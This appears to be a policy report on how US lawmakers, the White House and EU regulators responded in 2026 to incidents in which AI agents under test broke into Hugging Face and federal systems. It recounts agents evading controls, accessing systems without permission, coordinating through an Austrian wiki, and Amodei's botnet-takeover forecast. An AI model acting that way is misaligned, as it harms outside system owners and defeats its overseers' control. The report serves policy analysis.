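House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10. Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California led the letter to OpenAI, which 29 members signed, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. They asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls, and they asked Anthropic what precautions it had taken since (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The members cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected during some of OpenAI's earlier tests, and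 they called for hearings. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they could not compel the companies to answer.

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group asked for an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but not for money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit", though it accepted that the break-in was serious. If the group won, a court would have restricted a frontier developer before Congress did, using a law that wasn't written with AI agents in mind.

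### Senator Hawley's liability proposal

Hawley held the September 30 hearing in a small subcommittee he chairs, which is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 had taken part in the break-in. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how many similar incidents had gone unreported.

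At the hearing, Hawley argued that a company should be liable for damage its agent causes. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. At about the same time, he and Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as creating both criminal and civil liability.

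The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes different liability rules for operators and developers. An operator, the person or company running an agent, would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

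Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee why existing law might not be enough. Hacking statutes usually require proof that a person intended to break in, and no one at OpenAI appears to have intended that. Ohm thought that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law could already support civil claims, but that courts would take years to work out how. He recommended strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a rule that would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless.

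Hawley had held this view for some time. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would have classed AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems caused (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that this bill and Hawley's testing bill would set back American AI and the economy.

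Every leading developer now knows that its agents can hack, so under the 2026 version a developer's liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable precaution. Nobody has settled that, and California's SB 1047 had the same weakness. The threat of prison could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching voluntarily and then published them. Its lawyers might have advised against searching or publishing if the findings could become evidence in a criminal trial. Requiring companies to report incidents, with some protection for those that come forward, would reduce this problem.

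Some lawyers think new legislation is unnecessary. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, argued in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing law could do much of what new legislation would while Washington was in "complete political gridlock". By then, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harms that plaintiffs linked to ChatGPT.

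The best argument for Hawley's approach is that officials don't have to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability works less well at the extremes, because the damages for an incident like the one at Hugging Face might be trivial to a company of OpenAI's size, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

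Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would matter to a victim like Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had not agreed to anything.

### Divisions within each party

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. In August, Trump complained that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". On September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

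Among Republicans other than Hawley, Moran co-sponsored the kill switch bill and Obernolte co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. At the hearing, Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and openness in the industry, while Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stayed closer to the president's position and spoke mainly about competition with China.

Democrats agreed that the companies needed binding rules but not on how far to go. Lieu, Trahan and Murphy wanted specific requirements, such as a working off switch or compensation for victims. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reports that on August 10 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development of new models. In September he and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Gary Peters of Michigan was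 more cautious than either group and feared that slowing development could put the country at a disadvantage.

Even the narrower bills set different thresholds for a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The kill switch bill's threshold is much lower and covers some incidents that harm no one. A member who thinks the danger is mass casualties will prefer the FRONTIER Act's definition, while one who took the July incidents as a warning about control has more reason to prefer the kill switch bill's.

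A compromise is possible despite these disagreements. ControlAI wants much more than a kill switch but called the bill a step in the right direction. But the members who wanted a law did not control the schedule. Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the November election. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The argument about China

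Ernst made the main argument against regulation: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Peters said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could lose its lead if it adopted restrictions that China did not match.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted the premise. He said the Chinese government has severely restricted the internet and social media, and would hardly let rogue agents run loose in an economy and society it controls so closely. This is a good reply to the claim that China would leave its agents unsupervised, but a weaker one to Ernst, because a government can control how companies use AI at home and still want its developers to build more capable models as fast as possible.

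Neither Hawley's bill nor the kill switch bill would pause AI development. They would add some costs, and Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backed the kill switch bill, went further and argued that companies able to stop their agents would release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. He gave no evidence, but customers do have a reason to avoid an agent that might attack someone else's computers.

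The China argument applies more directly to proposals to slow AI development itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed at the hearing that the government move computing power away from automated AI research. He gave such automation an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. China could gain from American restraint if it continued this research, so a proposal like his is much easier to defend as part of an agreement between the two countries.

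### What changed, and how quickly

The incidents gave members of Congress an actual case to cite for a danger that only test scores had supported before. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that agents breaking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do. The Hawley–Murphy bill is probably the clearest example of a new kind of proposal, since it would extend hacking law to the kind of case revealed in July. But Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on a testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and its response remained at level 1.

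That does not refute the theory of focusing events. Congress took almost a year and a half to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though the damage covered hundreds of miles of coast. The first bills are more telling, because they changed little to fit the event their sponsors cited.

Some state legislators thought any law would come too late. After the break-in, Scott Wiener (sponsor of SB 53), Alex Bores (sponsor of the RAISE Act) and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that outsiders would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* quotes them as saying that the pact would not replace government action and that they were responding to the speed of developments.

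The Trump administration responded much more slowly to OpenAI's disclosure than to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. It signed an order on pre-release review 56 days after the Mythos announcement and restricted two models ten days later. In August, Reuters found that the administration had said very little in public about the incidents, and 56 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump had just called the danger a hoax. The administration's first major agreement with the companies after the incidents came on September 29, when executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

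The White House reacted less strongly to the July incidents than to Mythos, even though the July incidents did more harm. Congress moves more slowly than a president, but that can't explain the difference in the president's own reactions. The difference supports the view that agencies' interest in using Mythos mattered more than harm. The July incidents showed that companies could lose track of their own agents, which gave agencies nothing to use and strengthened the case for regulation that Trump opposed.

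The June order provided for government testing shortly before release, but the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, recommended that independent evaluators work inside the companies throughout development and that developers keep models' reasoning readable enough for people to inspect.

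## September to December 2026: calls to slow down and the White House accord

Until the summer of 2026, demands that AI companies slow down came mainly from outsiders. That summer the companies' own employees took up the idea, and in September several chief executives did too. President Trump dismissed the alarm on September 14, but on September 29 he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

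### Warnings from inside the companies

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total soon passed 1,200.

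The letter's main request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that did so alone would fall behind.

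Some of the companies had already taken similar positions. Axios reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Six days later Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the July letter as a company, but said in its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it expected a slowdown to become necessary only "at some point in the future".

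One resignation drew more of a response from politicians than a letter with more than a thousand signatures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on September 8 after three years. He accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives" as they competed to develop AI that improves itself. His posts on X reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A news agency report, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), credits him with setting off the alarm that Congress faced when it returned from its summer recess.

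Coxon was harder to dismiss as a former employee with a grievance because a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

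### Amodei's case for a slower pace

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. Amodei feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Most of the evidence for the acceleration came from the companies themselves, so outsiders could not easily check it.

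The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei granted that it had hurt no one and cost little, but he thought that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this forecast.

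Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from extra time with them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he argued that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

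His plan had three steps:

- each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

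Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, while METR's staff would be there only with the company's permission. The limits on progress depended on other companies and the US government, because competitors that agree to restrict what they develop may break antitrust law.

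Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. This was a large change from 2023, when no major developer paused, but supporting a collective slowdown did not require either man to slow down alone. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was in the lead when he proposed slowing down.

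### The first replies from Washington

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on Sunday, September 13, that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He proposed instead that members of Congress meet with the leading AI executives, and said he had raised the idea with Trump.

On Monday, Trump wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. The same day, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Congress must act if Trump did not. He demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier model testing, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure.

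The split did not follow party lines exactly. eNCA reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted the special session that Johnson was warning against. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to make AI a priority, but his party disagreed about whether to ban the most advanced systems or only require reviews and reports. The House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections, too few to settle these disagreements.

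### What the accord asks of companies

On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed with them the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, issued the same day, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

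*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made safety pledges to President Biden in 2023, are not on the list.

The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording.

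Under the accord's clause on internal controls, companies must monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models had accessed systems they should not have. Unlike Trump's June order, the clause covers biology and the period before a model is ready for review. But it sets no capability threshold and does not mention automated AI research, which was Amodei's first concern. It also does not commit companies to hold back models they cannot make safe, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 did.

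Each company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The clause does not give the team power to stop a training run or a release. The omission mattered because, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

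Under the accord, an independent auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe, since a weak control can still operate as intended. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies, but this is a generous reading because the clause does not require employee-like access.

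**Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors must receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find. This allows safety staff to bring concerns to the board even if executives don't want to listen. None of the four clauses requires a company to publish the reports or send them to the government.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. For now the accord is at level 2, the same as the 2023 pledges. Its requirement for an outside audit would reach level 4 if a law imposed it.

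Participants interpreted the accord differently. Trump compared it to a constitution, according to Basu in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership.

### Why officials think securities law gives the accord force

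The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials have argued that the law already provides one. According to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office, is among those who believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight.

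Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. Suppose an auditor tells a board committee that the system for monitoring AI agents has failed, and the company keeps telling investors that it works. Shareholders could sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a case. The directors could not easily claim ignorance, because they would have the audit report. An executive who might ignore a voluntary promise would therefore have a reason to fix the system, or at least to stop saying it works.

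The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

But securities law protects investors from being misled, not the public from dangerous models, so a company can comply by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors who read that will struggle to argue that the company hid the danger. If a break-in hurts an outsider but doesn't affect the share price, shareholders might have no claim. Companies whose shares trade publicly also face stricter requirements, and Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI would delay its own share sale. A company that fears being held to its promises can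 also make them vaguer, which is one way to follow WilmerHale's advice.

State law may be the better way to enforce the accord. California's SB 53 would require a large developer to follow the accord's controls if it wrote them into its safety framework, but no developer has to include them.

### The task force and its factions

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work out federal policy. Ruberry, in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), named its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Accounts of the leaders' titles differ. Curi called Kupor a co-chair, while Stan, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), listed Clayton as chair and Kupor, Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as vice chairs. The vice president, the defense and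 Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027.

Its members disagree about how much oversight there should be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked privately for some oversight, including the voluntary review of models that began in August. Curi's sources said leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through this review, which the Commerce Department manages. Sacks and Michael worry that a slowdown or new regulation would leave the leading companies facing less competition. Observers expect Clayton to bring the two sides together, as his job already requires him to do with the intelligence agencies.

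Kupor argued that the worst mistake would be to base regulation on "a static set of knowledge", because the technology would soon make the rules obsolete. This is a fair objection to a law that fixes a list of tests or a compute threshold, but it does not apply to one that lets an agency update its tests, as the administration's own June order does.

On December 3, 65 days after the signing, officials met the companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account:

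- by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place;
- by January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- by the same date, each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises, which was nearly impossible under the original text. The promises are still voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking one. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone outside it had completed an assessment.

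### Rival proposals for binding rules

Amodei returned to the subject in late November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation. He opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. He wanted a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside tests and evaluators, and wait before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

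Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and any others that showed certain "precursor" traits. The bill's reach depends heavily on which traits are listed, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. By then Casar was also promoting a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

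In September, senators from both parties were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but they had not published any text by mid-month.

Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, published its own programme, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), in December. It argues that companies and countries are in a race "without rules", and that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release. It also calls for governments to set limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent.

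| Proposal | What it would require | Response level if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, for comparison | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | 2 (in effect) |
| Senate draft on testing and reporting | Companies would test for catastrophic dangers and report them | Probably 3 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill | Developers would submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release | At least 4 |
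| Microsoft's programme | Government testing before release; graduated limits on autonomous AI research; reports of critical incidents; legal authority to restrict access to computing power if necessary | 5 |
| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessments; outside testing and audits; evaluators inside companies; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next; government power to block risky training | 5 |
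| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and its listed precursors; a pause in advanced development; a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 5 |

Amodei, Casar and Microsoft all wanted the law to limit how far AI systems can build their successors without people in charge. Casar would ban this, Amodei would impose a waiting period, and Microsoft would tighten the limits gradually. The accord does not address the issue.

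Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or a firm within it, gets rules written for its own benefit. The charge has some merit here. A limit on the pace of progress could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic at or near the front, and Amodei had promised in September that developers would keep their "commercial advantage" under coordinated pacing. Large companies can also afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones.

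But the details of the plan weaken the charge. A waiting period binds the company with the strongest model first and gives its rivals time to catch up. The duties would apply to frontier developers, so a small company would not face them until it had built a frontier model. Sacks's argument is also a poor defence of the accord, under which the leading companies choose their own controls and auditors and write the industry's standards together. Microsoft's version avoids part of the problem by leaving requirements and major decisions to the government.

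### Whether the warnings changed policy

The timing is some evidence that insiders' warnings had an effect. The White House and the companies reached no agreement in the two months after OpenAI's disclosure in July and the employees' letter a week later. The accord came 21 days after Coxon resigned and 17 days after Amodei's essay. Trump had just declared that AI needed no guardrail but himself, yet he signed a document calling for outside audits. One clause at least loosely resembles Amodei's request for evaluators.

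But in those three weeks OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had reached data at two federal agencies and tried to hack a third. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the run of safety failures rather than to the essays. The two explanations overlap, since the Hugging Face break-in was one of Amodei's reasons for speaking out. The incidents may have influenced the president partly by alarming people whose opinions he could not ignore. An election was also five weeks away, and autumn polls showed that voters were worried.

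There is good evidence that the administration also meant the accord to take the place of a law. Johnson had suggested a meeting with executives as the alternative to emergency legislation, and the White House held one 16 days later. At the meeting, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves and that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continued to oppose.

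No bill was close to a vote, however, and Johnson controlled what reached the House floor. If the accord was meant to prevent legislation, it must have been legislation in the next Congress. The accord has not satisfied the companies that signed it or their competitors. Amodei wrote his outline for binding rules two months after signing, and Microsoft followed within days.

Coxon and Amodei had asked for AI development to slow down, but nothing in the accord slows it. The companies agreed to monitor their models more closely and to let others verify that they were doing so. The warnings probably prompted the administration to act in September, but it kept the accord voluntary because it had long opposed regulating developers. Bessent and Wiles already favoured some oversight, so the warnings strengthened their side of an existing argument within the administration more than they changed anyone's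 mind.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. WilmerHale expects them to use subpoenas and hearings to examine how companies test models before release and how CAISI's work has changed. They can do that without Trump's consent, but they would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to turn the accord or any rival proposal into law.

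## The European Union and the United Kingdom, 2024 to 2026

The European Union and the United Kingdom had been preparing for dangerous frontier models before the incidents of 2026. The EU passed the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The UK hired experts to test models by agreement with the companies, and put off the AI law it had promised. By August 2026, EU officials could order a model off the market (level 5) but had few people to examine one. The UK had one of the strongest testing teams in any government but remained at level 2.

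### How the AI Act treats the most capable models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and member states added them after ChatGPT became popular. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, but negotiators kept binding duties for the most powerful models.

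The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect public health, safety or society, and could spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. This flexibility, if officials use it, addresses much of the criticism of compute thresholds.

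Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". For the first year, the European Commission could not punish developers who failed to comply. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission still describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice".

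On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that companies also risk fines for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold a formal dialogue in which the company could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding.

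EU lawmakers changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026, but not for frontier models. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were being negotiated, noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

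### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act does not explain how to test a model or when a risk is too high. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that supplies much of this detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can more easily show that it is obeying the law.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. For each danger, the signatory divides risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain which tiers are acceptable and leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the danger. The tiers are in effect capability thresholds,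 which each company still sets for itself.

The company then tests the model with up-to-date methods and enough time and computing power to draw out its abilities. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or no suitable evaluator is available. It explains its results and its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally before release.

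A signatory may go ahead only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, or add safeguards and assess it again. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but in the EU a regulator reads their reasoning and can penalise them. The AI Office does not approve releases, however, and companies need not wait for an answer after submitting their reports.

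The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

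*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

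### Gaps in the rules on biological risk

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that companies still have wide discretion over how they test for biological danger and what they tell the AI Office. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats. For example, an official could not have compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 uplift trials, because only Anthropic had removed its model's safeguards.

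Companies have also mostly tested the versions they offer to the general public. Some now run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that the public version refuses to give. These programmes rely mainly on vetting to prevent misuse, and testing the public version's refusals does not show how well the vetting works.

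The third gap is in how companies respond to worrying evidence they find before or after release. The AI Office has little insight into who in the company hears about the evidence, how serious it has to be before anyone acts, or what they do next. GovAI recommends that companies tie each capability threshold to a named response, report uplift in a standard format, and set up procedures for monitoring models and reporting biological incidents after release.

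A standard format for reporting uplift results looks like the easiest of these recommendations to adopt, since companies already run the trials. Companies could still use different tests. Requiring a single test would be a mistake while researchers are still learning which tests predict real danger. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

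In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories made the broader objection that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much compute a company had used (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Enforcement so far

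The Commission's powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By early December, officials had used only their power to request information, which is the mildest.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 24 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| September 7 | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
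| September 11 | A Commission spokesman mentions the power to recall models |
| October | The AI Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins |
| November | The Commission presses both companies for more details |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January |

The August requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not yet had informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The requests look like routine supervision and would probably have happened without any incident.

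*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November, officials also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

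A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a formal investigation, a fine or an order to restrict a model.

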